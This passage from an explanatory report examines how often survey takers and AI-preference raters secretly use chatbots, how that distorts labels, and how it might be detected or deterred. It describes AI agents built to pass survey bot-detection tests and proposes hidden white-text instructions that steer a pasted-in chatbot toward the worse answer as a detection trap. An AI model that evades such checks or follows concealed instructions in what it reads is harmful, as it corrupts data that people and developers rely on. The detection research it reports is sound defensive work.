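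Prolific paid for the study and built the tool. In a test, the tool correctly classified all 125 surveys that AI had completed and all 124 that people had completed. Westwood, who declined to take part in the project, points out that outside researchers can't check the tool.

An audit by university researchers reached similar conclusions about Prolific. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five that flagged many agents but hardly any people, then applied them to survey takers from seven online sources.

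| Source | Number of people | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Five other online sources | 76 to 205 each | 8.6% to 19.6% |
| MTurk, through the company CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

The figure for Prolific was not clearly different from that for people tested in person. A failure also doesn't prove an agent took the survey, because someone who looks up an answer and pastes it in can fail too.

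These audits support the critics on how common agents are, at least on Prolific. Westwood's warning is still partly justified, because the audit's tests never detected an agent designed with full knowledge of them. But that agent took 22.5 minutes to complete the survey and cost $6.23 to run, while participants earned $1, so using it would lose money.

The two audits provide little evidence about workers who ask a chatbot for help with only a few questions, and Zhang, Walatka and colleagues warn that their tests may miss such people. The chat histories are better evidence of this kind of use. Such use also matters most for preference labels, where a rater might read the easy pairs and give the hard ones to a chatbot.

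### What does this imply for preference labels?

None of these studies measured how often people use chatbots to choose between two answers. Luna had a separate category for evaluation and annotation, but Sehgal and colleagues combined it with personal stories and attitudes in their results. The combined category appeared in 55.1% of assisted submissions, and there is no way to tell how many of these involved rating or comparing texts.

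Of the assisted submissions, 52.6% included chatbot help with a *bounded response*, such as a choice from a list, a rating or an exact answer. A preference label is also a bounded response, so it isn't safe to assume that raters don't use chatbots just because they don't have to write anything.

But the 52.6% is a share of the assisted submissions, which were rare. Only about 0.5% of all submissions included an assisted bounded response. Surveys also contain many multiple-choice questions, so the share could be high even if workers seldom seek help with any one of them.

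Xu and Malkin's survey suggests that people who use a chatbot for written answers don't always use it for multiple-choice questions. Only 67.4% of suspected chatbot users correctly answered a multiple-choice question that checked whether they had understood a paragraph, compared with 90.9% of the other participants. All three chatbots that the researchers tried answered it correctly, so many suspected users had probably chosen an answer themselves without reading carefully. Most suspected users came from MTurk, however, so the difference may have more to do with the platform than with chatbots.

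Raters also have more reason to use a chatbot when the answers they compare are long. A chatbot could save a rater half an hour on two long answers about computer code. Pasting two short answers into a chatbot may take longer than reading them, and a careless rater can click at random in a second. The higher rate of assistance in longer and better-paid tasks fits this pattern and suggests that 1% may be too low for difficult comparisons.

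The 1% figure also comes from a single platform, Prolific, which has better data quality than MTurk. It covers only ChatGPT, though 76.5% of the donors used another AI service more than once a month. The donors were volunteers, and people who often use ChatGPT against the rules may be less willing to hand over their records. Those who refused had used ChatGPT about as much overall as those who agreed, but they may not have used it equally often on studies. However, the researchers recruited only regular ChatGPT users, which probably raised the rate. They can't tell whether the true figure for Prolific is higher or lower.

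An average over thousands of studies is also a poor forecast for any one labelling project. A project may rely on a few dozen raters who each label thousands of similar pairs, and a rater who finds that a chatbot works for one pair may use it for the rest. If two of 40 raters did this, and everyone labelled the same number of pairs, 5% of the labels would come from a chatbot. Many companies hire contractors instead of crowdworkers, and none of these studies included contractors.

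## Do the people who rate AI answers use chatbots, and what does that do to the labels?

Some raters use chatbots, against the rules of the projects that pay them. Contractors have admitted it to reporters, and one company that hires them has confirmed it, but these accounts don't show how common it is. When several raters use the same chatbot, their labels share its mistakes, even though a chatbot's label may well be more accurate than a hurried person's.

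### What contractors have told reporters

For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article on the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. One document bans reviewers, who check other contractors' work, from using AI, including grammar checkers and translation. Two of the three contractors said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One admitted to using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

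Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to train AI models. Mercor replied that its contracts forbid using language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one. In Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a Mercor spokeswoman acknowledged that some contractors had been caught using AI to critique AI. Mercor has little reason to invent that admission, so it is stronger evidence than an anonymous account.

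In June 2026, Matthew Sparkes reported similar stories from several workers in *New Scientist*. According to the opening of his article, quoted in *Coprophagia Is Bad For You* (2026), on DSHR's Blog, the practice is "seemingly widespread". HuffPost Greece summarised three of the accounts, all under invented names:

- "Alice" said that every company she had worked for had clear rules against using AI and tried to catch people, but that she didn't think they could stop it.
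- "Bob" used AI in breach of the rules and was then promoted to a job that included catching others who did. He worked for Outlier, according to an excerpt that the forum user Infrapink posted.
- "Carol" first used a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines, because she was terrified of losing her income. She later ran everything through one.

The account closest to preference labelling comes from a 2023 article by Josh Dzieza, quoted on DSHR's Blog. It describes a Kenyan annotator who ran several accounts and got high marks for quality. When Dzieza spoke to him, he was using ChatGPT to rate another chatbot's answers on seven criteria.

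### What these accounts can't show

One of Cox's contractors said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Out of 5,000 people, "tons" could mean 50 (1%) or 1,500 (30%). The contractor was also describing only the people who were caught, which may not include everyone who used AI.

Many of the accounts are also about writing. Carol's recent projects involved inventing scenarios, and OpenAI's reviewers look for signs such as repeated words and too many dashes, which can't appear when a contractor only picks between two answers. Contractors may therefore use chatbots less for choices than for written work, or they may use them just as much and get caught less often.

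Low pay is probably part of the reason, but not all of it. Alice blamed starvation wages and projects that end without warning. But Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports pay of over $50 an hour on Project Lily, an OpenAI rating project. A reviewer on that project called the work "very rote" and said the guidelines were changeable and often self-contradictory. Cox doesn't say which projects the dismissed contractors worked on, but the one with the termination letter complained of finding no joy in the work and said they "needed a little boost".

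A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about spoiling labels without a chatbot, by either paying no attention and choosing at random or deliberately choosing the worst answer.

### Are chatbot labels more accurate than crowd labels?

Chatbots could already outperform crowdworkers on some labelling tasks in 2023. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and MTurk workers the same instructions for sorting 6,183 tweets and news articles, for example by topic or by whether they were about content moderation. The chatbot's accuracy, measured against labels from trained research assistants, was about 25 percentage points higher on average than the workers'.

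That comparison favored the chatbot, because the researchers measured the accuracy of individual workers, while a real project would pool several labels and remove bad workers. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested a more realistic process. Over two weeks in 2023, 415 MTurk workers sorted 3,177 pieces of text from scientific abstracts into five categories, such as "method" and "finding". Each piece got 20 labels in each of two versions of the task. A biomedical expert on the research team supplied the correct answers.

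| Source of the final label | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of all workers | 44.2% or 47.7%, depending on the version |
| Best method, without the removed workers | 81.5% |
| GPT-4 | 83.6% |
| A second expert | 85.9% |

The best method estimated how reliable each worker was and gave more weight to the more reliable ones. That made the crowd almost as accurate as GPT-4, but only after a good deal of management. Labelling one abstract cost about $17 with 40 workers, compared with $0.61 with GPT-4.

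More recent work supports this. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared labels on tasks from 14 papers and found that language models agreed with the human coders more than crowdworkers did. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.329 for the models and 0.199 for the crowdworkers. In three of the 14 papers, the crowdworkers agreed more with the human coders.

All of these were classification tasks in which experts could identify a correct label. When the task is to choose between two answers, researchers usually have to compare the chatbot's choice with that of a majority of people instead. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) did this for 400 pairs of conversations about dementia care, with three human votes on each pair. The language model gave the same label as the majority 81.3% of the time.

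In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people on Prolific compared written arguments. A language model matched the majority 72.0% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 56.0% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a typical person agrees with a majority more often than with one other person. If two people agree 56% of the time, a typical person sides with the majority of a large group at most 67% of the time. The model was therefore somewhat better than a typical person at predicting what most people would choose, but by less than the 16-point gap between the two figures.

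### When two of three raters use the same chatbot

In the earlier example, three independent raters are each right on 75% of pairs, and their majority vote is right on 84.4%. Suppose two of them paste every pair into the same chatbot, which is right on 80% of pairs, and submit its answer. Their individual labels get better, but they always vote together, so the third rater can never change the result. The majority vote is therefore right on only 80% of pairs, the same as the chatbot.

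The table shows what happens as more of the three raters switch to a chatbot. In the last column, each of them uses a different chatbot that is also right 80% of the time, and the chatbots' mistakes are independent.

| Raters who use a chatbot | Majority right: same chatbot | Majority right: different chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| One | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Two | 80% | 88.0% |
| Three | 80% | 89.6% |

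A single chatbot user improves the majority label, because his vote becomes more accurate and is still independent of the others. The same person would do much more harm by guessing. If one rater chooses at random, the majority is right 75% of the time. If one rater judges as well as the others but deliberately picks the answer he thinks is worse, the majority is right 65.6% of the time.

The loss from shared errors also depends on how accurate the chatbot is. If two of three raters use a chatbot that is right on 90% of pairs, the majority is right 90% of the time, which is better than three honest raters would do. But hiring more raters helps less when most of them use the same chatbot. If five of nine raters use the 80% chatbot, the majority is right 80% of the time, compared with 95.1% for nine honest raters, so the company has paid for nine labels that are together no more accurate than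 one from the chatbot.

The example assumes that the chatbot gives both raters the same answer, which is nearly true in practice. When Gilardi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same text twice, it gave the same label 91% of the time at its normal randomness setting and 97% at a lower one.

Real chatbots also don't make independent mistakes, so the last column is too optimistic. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight language models compare chatbot answers that contained advertising. In one condition, any two models gave the same verdict on about 73% of items. The models' majority vote matched human choices less well than a single small model trained on human preferences did, so their agreement didn't mean they were all correct, and pooling them didn't remove the ways they differed from people.

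Using a mix of chatbots may still help somewhat. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of small models from different families matched human ratings more closely than one large model did.

### Why measured agreement rises

Two honest raters in the example agree on 62.5% of pairs. If two of three raters use the same chatbot, they agree with each other on every pair, and each agrees with the honest rater on 65%. Average agreement therefore rises from 62.5% to 76.7%, while the accuracy of the majority vote falls from 84.4% to 80%.

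Given 76.7% agreement, the earlier formula estimates that individual raters are about 87% accurate and that their majority vote is about 95% accurate. The three raters' true accuracy averages 78%, and their majority vote is 80% accurate.

The honest rater also looks like the worst of the three, because she agrees with her colleagues 65% of the time, while each chatbot user averages 82.5%. A project that keeps the raters who agree most with each other would drop her first. Showing raters the same pair twice wouldn't reveal the chatbot use either, since the chatbot will usually make the same choice again.

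In the data from Gilardi and colleagues, two runs of the chatbot agreed with each other more often than two trained assistants (79% on average) or two crowdworkers (56%) did. Yet it was right only 59% of the time on one set of tweets, even though it had only two categories to choose from, relevant and irrelevant. Across all the tasks, consistent labels were somewhat more likely to be accurate (a correlation of 0.36).

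Raters who use different chatbots can still end up with similar labels, because the models often agree. *MindTailor* (2026) had three language models compare emotional-support conversations. Excluding ties, each pair of models agreed on 82% to 91% of items. The study compares this with 81% agreement between people, reported by Zheng and colleagues in 2023. The human figure comes from different conversations, which may explain part of the difference.

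### Whose preference does the label record?

It hardly matters whether a person or a chatbot catches the date error in the Canberra example. But when the choice is between a short answer and a full history, the company wants to know which one people prefer, and a chatbot can only predict that. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the model's prediction differed from the majority's choice on 28% of pairs.

A company that wants a chatbot's opinion can also get it far more cheaply by asking the chatbot directly. Even in 2023, a label from ChatGPT cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the price on MTurk. The company would then know which labels came from a machine and could check them, give them less weight or leave them out. If raters secretly use a chatbot, the company pays the human price and doesn't know which labels to treat this way.

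When raters use a chatbot to choose between answers, its biases enter the labels. Besides the preference for longer answers described earlier, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* lists two biases of language models: their choices depend on which answer comes first, and they favour text they wrote themselves. Later research linked the preference for their own text to how familiar the text is to the model, so it can extend to text from other models. A rater can reduce the effect of answer order by asking twice with the answers swapped, but someone who uses a chatbot to save time is unlikely to do so.

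A model's bias towards its own text could matter a great deal when contractors use ChatGPT to rate ChatGPT's answers. Tom's Hardware reports that reviewers on Project Lily check whether answers overuse "AI-speak", emojis or flattery. These checks are meant to catch things that irritate people, but a model that writes in the same style may not mark them down. This risk is plausible but unmeasured. Nobody quoted in the press reports compared the contractors' chatbot-made ratings with human ones.

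Sparkes's article also raised the fear of model collapse, in which models get worse from training on text that other models wrote. The concern applies more directly to the conversations that contractors write than to their choices between answers. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham doubts that collapse is happening. He told *New Scientist* that even 10% human data is enough to prevent it, according to HuffPost Greece.

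### Can open use of AI improve labels?

Carol's original habit of making her own choice and then asking a chatbot whether she had missed a rule or a factual error might well produce better labels, and they would still express her own preferences. A ban on all AI use forbids this as well as copying.

The experiment by He and colleagues gives this view some support. They pooled GPT-4's labels with the crowd workers' labels, and the best combination was right 87.5% of the time, compared with 83.6% for GPT-4 alone and 81.5% for the best crowd result. It was also slightly more accurate than the second expert. The improvement was possible because the workers were better at recognising findings, while GPT-4 was better at the other four categories.

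But the researchers tried eight ways of pooling the labels on each of the two versions of the task, and only two of the 16 combinations beat GPT-4 alone. Adding more workers generally made the result worse. Both successful combinations used methods that estimate how far to trust each source, and both used the version of the task with a time lock to prevent hasty work. Simply counting GPT-4 as another vote gave worse results than using GPT-4 alone.

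In the experiment, the researchers ran GPT-4 only after the workers had finished, so no worker saw its suggestions. A rater who sees the chatbot's choice first may just accept it, and then her label adds no independent information, even if everyone knows she had help. A project that allows AI assistance could avoid this by recording the rater's own choice before showing her the chatbot's, and keeping both.

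## Can chatbot use by raters be detected or prevented?

Companies can check a worker's writing for phrasing typical of chatbots, but few detection methods work on preference labels because most need text that the worker wrote. A label such as "Answer 1 is better" looks the same whether the rater read both answers or pasted them into ChatGPT. One method needs only the raters' choices, but researchers have tested it only on simulated chatbot users.

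### Text classifiers

Text classifiers can fail even when they have text to analyze. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) tested six detectors on human answers to three surveys from before 2020 and on chatbot answers to the same questions. They measured the chance that a detector gives a random chatbot submission a higher suspicion score than a random human one (AUC), so guessing gives 0.5. When a model wrote each answer from the question alone, the best detector scored between 0.81 and 0.93, depending on the survey. When an AI agent imitated a particular person throughout the survey, the highest score in each setting averaged only 0.61.

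A project can ask raters to justify their choices, as Nvidia did for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, so that a classifier can check the justifications for chatbot-written text. But the classifier can miss raters who take their choice from a chatbot and write the reason themselves, and it could flag labels from raters who made their own choice and only used a chatbot to tidy up their English.

### Copying, timing and test questions

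Xu and Malkin identified most suspected chatbot users by looking for people who copied survey text and pasted in answers. A rater who asks a chatbot to compare two responses has nothing to paste, because she only has to click her choice. If she sends the chatbot a screenshot, she doesn't copy any text either. Copying alone is weak evidence, since careful raters may copy a phrase into a search engine to check a fact.

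Frequent tab switching is not a much better sign of chatbot use. A rule based on it agreed with Xu and Malkin's main test for 79.9% of participants. But the main test flagged only 46 of the 199 participants, so flagging nobody would have agreed with it for 77%.

Speed doesn't identify chatbot users either. Suspected users spent a median of 607 seconds on the survey, compared with 372 for everyone else, although this difference could be due to chance. Very fast labels do show that a rater skipped some of the text, since two 300-word answers take 90 seconds to read at 400 words a minute. But a label given after 20 seconds could come from a guess, a quick impression or a chatbot.

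Gold questions catch raters who guess, but they can miss raters who use chatbots, because chatbots usually get clear-cut pairs right. Xu and Malkin had more success with open questions such as "If you could have dinner with anyone, who would it be?" Sixteen of the 46 suspected chatbot users named a scientist or technologist, while only one of the other participants did. This test requires a written answer.

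Hidden instructions could help detect chatbot use in preference labeling. A project could add white text on a white background telling a chatbot to choose the obviously worse answer. Raters wouldn't see the instruction, but a chatbot would receive it if a rater pasted in the text. This would probably fail if the rater used a screenshot instead. Xu and Malkin mention anecdotal reports of success with hidden instructions in surveys but did not test them.

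Asking raters whether they used a chatbot works for any kind of task, but many users don't admit it, as Veselovsky and colleagues found.

### Patterns across a person's answers

Wang and colleagues did better by looking at all of a respondent's answers together. Their agents answered more optional questions than people did, stayed closer to the question, wrote answers of more uniform length and rarely gave the one- or two-word answers that people often give. A detector that compared each respondent's habits with those of five known humans raised the average AUC from 0.61 to 0.75.

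The detector is still not accurate enough to justify accusing anyone. With the threshold set to flag 5% of human respondents, it caught 27.7% of the agents. If 50 of 1,000 respondents were agents, it would flag about 14 agents and 48 humans.

These habits don't exist in a list of clicks, but the idea of judging a rater by many answers at once still applies.

### Peer prediction

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, developed a method for multiple-choice labels. It is a form of peer prediction, which scores people by how well their answers predict other people's, without any known right answers. Ordinary peer prediction would reward raters who use the same chatbot, because they predict each other very well. The new method first removes the agreement that a chatbot can explain:

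1. The company has a chatbot label the pairs.
2. It sorts the pairs by the chatbot's choice, so that one group contains all the pairs where the chatbot chose answer 1 and another contains those where it chose answer 2.
3. Within each group, it checks how often a rater agrees with a colleague on the same pair.
4. It then compares the rater's label on one pair with the colleague's label on a different pair from the same group. This shows how often they would agree just because both tend to choose what the chatbot chose.
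5. It subtracts the second rate from the first and averages the result over the groups and colleagues.

With two options, the expected score for raters i and j is

S = Σₖ P(Z = k) × [P(same label, same pair | Z = k) − P(same label, different pairs | Z = k)]

where Z is the company's chatbot label and k is 1 or 2. On a longer scale, two labels count as agreeing if they occur together more often on the same pair than on different pairs.

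In the earlier example, honest raters are right on 75% of pairs and the chatbot on 80%. Suppose answers 1 and 2 are each the better one half the time. When the chatbot chooses answer 1, an honest rater also chooses it 65% of the time (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25). If two honest raters judge different pairs from this group, they choose the same answer number 54.5% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²). If they judge the same pair, they agree 62.5% of the time. Their score is the difference, 8 points.

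| Raters compared | Agree on the same pair | Agree on different pairs | Score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest raters | 62.5% | 54.5% | 8.0 |
| Honest rater and chatbot user | 65% | 65% | 0 |
| Two chatbot users | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Honest rater and chatbot user, chatbot varies | 65% | 62.1% | 2.9 |
| Two chatbot users, chatbot varies | 90.5% | 82.8% | 7.7 |

In the first three rows, the chatbot always gives the same answer. Raters who use it agree with each other most but score zero, because the company's own chatbot labels fully explain their agreement.

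In the last two rows, the chatbot departs from its usual choice at random on 5% of pairs, so two runs match 90.5% of the time, about as often as Gilardi and colleagues found for GPT-3.5. The company's single run no longer explains everything the chatbot users have in common, and two chatbot users together score almost as high as two honest raters.

Which group scores higher then depends on how many raters use the chatbot. If a fifth do, honest raters average 7.0 points and chatbot users 3.8. If four-fifths do, honest raters average 3.9 and chatbot users 6.7.

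### When does the score work?

Zhang and colleagues prove that honest work earns the highest score under certain conditions. The conditions concern how much two sets of labels, A and B, still have in common once the company's chatbot label is known:

I(A; B | Z) = Σ_z P(z) Σ_a,b |P(a, b | z) − P(a | z) × P(b | z)|

This is zero if one label gives no further information about the other.

The company can rule out every way of cheating, even blending one's own view with the chatbot's, only if its chatbot labels explain nearly everything that chatbot users' labels have in common, both with each other and with the right answers. The researchers found that these conditions generally failed in real data.

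A weaker condition is enough for raters who judge some pairs honestly and copy or guess on the rest. Two honest raters must have more in common than two chatbot users do, and more than an honest rater and a chatbot user do. This condition generally held if the company used the same model as the raters. The one exception was GPT-4 on preference labels, where two GPT-4 users had more in common (a score of 0.256) than two people did (0.225).

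The proofs also assume that honest raters and chatbots agree only because both recognise the right answer. Preference raters may instead share a taste or a bias. If most of them favour confident answers and the chatbot doesn't, their extra agreement with each other raises their scores. An honest rater with unusual tastes scores poorly, and one who always makes the same choices as the chatbot scores zero.

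### Tests on simulated chatbot users

Zhang and colleagues tested the score on 10,461 preference pairs with labels from Prolific workers, and on 3,459 social media comments that MTurk workers had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic. Nobody knew which workers had cheated, so the researchers treated the original labels as honest and replaced some workers with simulated cheaters. In these simulations, up to 20% of workers took every label from a chatbot, up to another 20% guessed, and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common label.

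The table gives the AUC on the preference pairs, which here is the chance that an original worker outscores a simulated cheater. It compares the new score with a standard 1979 method by Dawid and Skene, which alternates between estimating the right answers and estimating each worker's error rates.

| Source of the chatbot labels | Dawid and Skene's method | New score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
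| GPT-3.5 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The older method did at least as well with every model except GPT-4, probably because the weaker models' choices were so unlike people's that raters who used them were easy to detect. The new score's advantage is that it still worked when the chatbot was good. With GPT-4, the AUC of each older method fell to 0.45 or lower in the worst tenth of trials, while the new score's fell only to 0.77. The new score worked on these pairs even though the weaker condition failed, perhaps because chatbot users were always a minority, as in the numerical example.

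Real chatbot users would be harder to find than the simulated ones, who never made their own choices and used a model the company knew. When the company doesn't know the model, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating each rater's score with several models and keeping the lowest. Even in the simulations, some of the original workers scored below the average cheater. They may have cheated too, or had harder pairs to compare.

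### Asking workers not to use chatbots

In July 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues tested ways to deter chatbot use in their abstract-summarising task. They randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine groups of about 80. Some workers read no request about chatbots, some read an indirect request to use their own words, and some read a direct request not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, with a warning that the researchers would monitor this. The researchers also showed some workers the abstract as an image and disabled copying and pasting for others. The table shows the classifier's estimates of chatbot use.

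| Request | No obstacle | Abstract as image | No copying or pasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

The direct request combined with either obstacle cut estimated chatbot use by more than 40%. The indirect request had no clear effect. Because the direct request included the warning about monitoring, the experiment can't show whether workers responded to the ban or to the fear of getting caught.

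Trying to prevent chatbot use can also make it harder to detect. One of the researchers' strict rules for identifying chatbot text relied on blank lines that appeared when people pasted from ChatGPT's web page, which can't happen when pasting is disabled. People may also be less willing to admit to using a chatbot after being explicitly asked not to.

The direct request seems to have made the summaries worse. Among summaries that the classifier labeled human, it lowered the share of important keywords that workers kept by 6.2%. Undetected chatbot use may explain some of this drop. Chatbot summaries kept more keywords (40.1%, compared with 31.2% for human ones), so any that the classifier missed would have raised the average in the groups without the request. The drop was also the only clear effect among eight comparisons, so it may be partly due to chance.

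### Later tests on Prolific and MTurk

In 2025, Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants to agree to complete the drone survey without AI, explaining that they wanted the "real opinions of real people". Their rules flagged none of these participants, compared with four of the 50 who were not asked. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

A request not to use AI may also stop some AI agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three commercial browser agents to fill in the survey. Google's Gemini did not complete any version of it. With the request, Anthropic's Claude completed none of 30 attempts, down from 17 of 30 without it. Perplexity's agent still completed seven of 30, but always selected the option saying it could not guarantee to avoid AI.

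Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for 51 people on MTurk. Almost 30% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about combining personal data. 13.7% had no keystroke data, which suggests that they had switched off or altered the survey's code. Xu and Malkin estimate that at least 27.5% may have used a chatbot anyway. That figure isn't comparable with the 83.7% they suspected when pasting was possible, because their usual test relied on pasting. They advise against disabling copying and pasting, though they think it might work better on other platforms.

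These obstacles would probably be even less effective for preference labels. Raters only have to click, so disabling pasting wouldn't stop them from using a chatbot, and current chatbots can read answers shown as images. Using images could also make honest raters' labels worse, because it would be harder for them to look up a doubtful date.

### Do workers lose money if they use a chatbot?

Researchers on Prolific hardly ever catch chatbot use. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved and paid for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, compared with 99.7% of the others. The rate was also 99.7% for submissions in which ChatGPT had helped with a choice, a rating or another bounded response.

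Explicit bans made no visible difference. Sehgal and colleagues identified 61 assisted submissions for tasks that banned chatbot use, confirming the ban from instructions that appeared in the workers' exchanges with ChatGPT. One worker withdrew a submission, and researchers paid for the other 60. None of those 60 were rejected, but the sample is small enough that the true rejection rate could still be as high as about 5%.

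The researchers who paid may have missed the chatbot use, or noticed it and paid anyway. Prolific has complicated rules about when a researcher can reject a submission, and its optional chatbot detector covers only open-ended questions, so a company that collects preference labels there would have to find its own evidence. Contractors face a greater risk, since some have lost their jobs for using AI.

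### Screening raters instead of single labels

A few workers account for most of the assisted submissions, so Sehgal and colleagues recommend that platforms combine warning signs from many studies and vet workers rather than individual answers. They cite research by Hauser and colleagues in which such vetting improved data quality on MTurk.

Peer prediction also needs many labels from each rater. In the numerical example, a single pair hardly distinguishes an honest rater from a chatbot user. After 180 pairs, about the average per rater in the preference data that Zhang and colleagues used, chance typically moves a rater's score by about 5 points. That is a large error when honest raters average 8 points and chatbot users average zero. After 2,000 pairs, chance typically moves the score by only about 1.5 points.

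Unlike a one-off survey, a labelling project that employs the same people for weeks can collect that many labels. If a rater's score is low, the project could then check her work or ask her to explain some choices in a live call. A low score would not justify withholding pay, because she may just have unusual tastes.

Occasional chatbot use may go undetected even with thousands of labels. If a rater in the example asks a chatbot about one pair in 20 and judges the rest herself, her score falls only from 8.0 to 7.6 points.

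## What do noisy labels do to the model trained on them?

No screening method catches every bad label, so some end up in the training data. Random errors mostly weaken the signal, so the model learns the same preferences less well. But when raters share a bias, the model learns it too, and training can exaggerate it.

### How random errors shrink a preference

Suppose that a share p of careful raters would choose answer 1, and that a share e of all labels then flips at random. The share of labels that favour answer 1 becomes

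p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

If 90% of careful raters would choose the short, correct answer about Canberra and one label in five flips, the recorded share for that answer is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. The first term is the choices of that answer that are recorded correctly, and the second is the choices of the other answer that flip. In the Bradley-Terry model, the correct answer's lead shrinks from 2.2 points to 1.0.

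The formula can also be written as p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). If e is 20%, every preference moves 40% of the way towards an even split. The more popular answer still gets most of the labels as long as fewer than half of the labels flip. A developer who knew e could calculate p from p′, but agreement rates alone aren't enough to determine e.

More labels can make up for a weaker signal. On a close pair, the number of labels needed to tell which answer people prefer grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the share of labels flipped. Compared with no flips, it takes about 2.8 times as many labels when 20% are flipped, 25 times as many at 40% and 100 times as many at 45%.

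But more labels don't restore the size of the leads. When e is 20%, an answer that 60% of people prefer keeps about 60% of its lead, while one that 99% prefer keeps only about 30%. A reward model fitted to these labels will underestimate how much worse a terrible answer is than a mediocre one.

### Experiments that add errors on purpose

To measure the effect on a language model, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, needed labels with a known error rate. They trained a large reward model on human preferences and treated its verdicts as correct. A much smaller language model wrote pairs of summaries and chatbot replies, and the reward model labelled them. The researchers then corrupted a chosen share of the labels and trained the small model on them with DPO. They tried three kinds of error:

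- flips that are equally likely on every pair;
- flips that are more likely on close pairs, as in the Bradley-Terry formula;
- flips that come from adding a random amount to each answer's score.

The large reward model then compared the trained model's answers with those of the same model before this training. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but it made the model worse when half of them were. This fits the formula, in which the number of labels needed rises slowly at first and then very steeply as the error rate increases.

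All three kinds of error did about the same damage at the same error rate. The type of noise could still matter in other settings, because the experiment tested only errors that affect each pair independently, not biases shared across pairs. The researchers also had a lot of data, with four pairs for each of about 93,000 training examples in the summary task. The same error rate might do more damage in a project with a few thousand labels.

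Gao and colleagues then tried dropping pairs on which neither answer had a clear lead. This helped against the second and third kinds of error, which are concentrated on close pairs, even when it removed more than half of the data. It didn't help against errors that were equally common everywhere, because the remaining labels were just as likely to be wrong. The filter also relied on the large reward model that had supplied the correct labels. Outside the experiment, a developer doesn't have such a model and would have to estimate which pairs are close.

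### Does it help to keep only the labels that raters agree on?

Agreement between raters is one way to estimate which pairs are clear. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) used human preferences to train a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk or run. Fifty people compared each pair of movements, and the researchers used the majority label. Training only on pairs with high agreement did not meaningfully improve the figure's performance.

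One likely reason is that people agree most when one movement is obviously better, and the reward model may already rank those pairs correctly. The model could learn more from the closer pairs, though their labels are noisier. The task had a computable measure of success and nothing to read, so the result may not carry over to chatbot answers. But the result does fit with OpenAI's summarisation project, where removing raters who often disagreed with the researchers didn't help.

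The same study shows that pooling can't fix every problem with human labels. Metcalf and colleagues also trained figures on labels that a program calculated from the task's own scoring rule. Human labels worked better than the program's in the first round, when the movements were mostly random, but after the last round the figures trained on human labels did worse. In standing, they earned 61% of the score of a figure trained directly on the scoring rule, compared with 96% for those trained on the program's labels. The percentages were 80% and 91% for walking, and 53% and 60% for running.

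With 50 raters per pair, the raters' independent mistakes should have mostly cancelled out, except on the closest pairs. The researchers think that people found it harder to choose once all the movements were nearly right. A shared misunderstanding may also have contributed, because a figure trained on human labels to "walk" learned to run instead, with both feet off the ground at once.

### Training on labels that favour length

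In 2023, Singhal and colleagues studied length bias throughout the training process. They trained a reward model on each of three datasets and used each one to train a seven-billion-parameter language model. Only one of the datasets, WebGPT, had labels from raters.

To find out how much of the improvement came from length, they sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each band. They also ran the training again with a reward that ignored content altogether. It was highest at a target length L and fell off on both sides:

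reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The win rates below compare each trained model with its starting point.

| Dataset | Average length, before → after training | Share of reward gain left at equal length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 → 257 tokens | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 tokens | 27% | 63% | 64% |

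The 2% for WebGPT is less certain than it looks because few answers after training were as short as the original ones, so few length bands contained enough of both for a good comparison. When the researchers used a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, answers stayed shorter and the share rose to 15%, but length still accounted for most of the gain.

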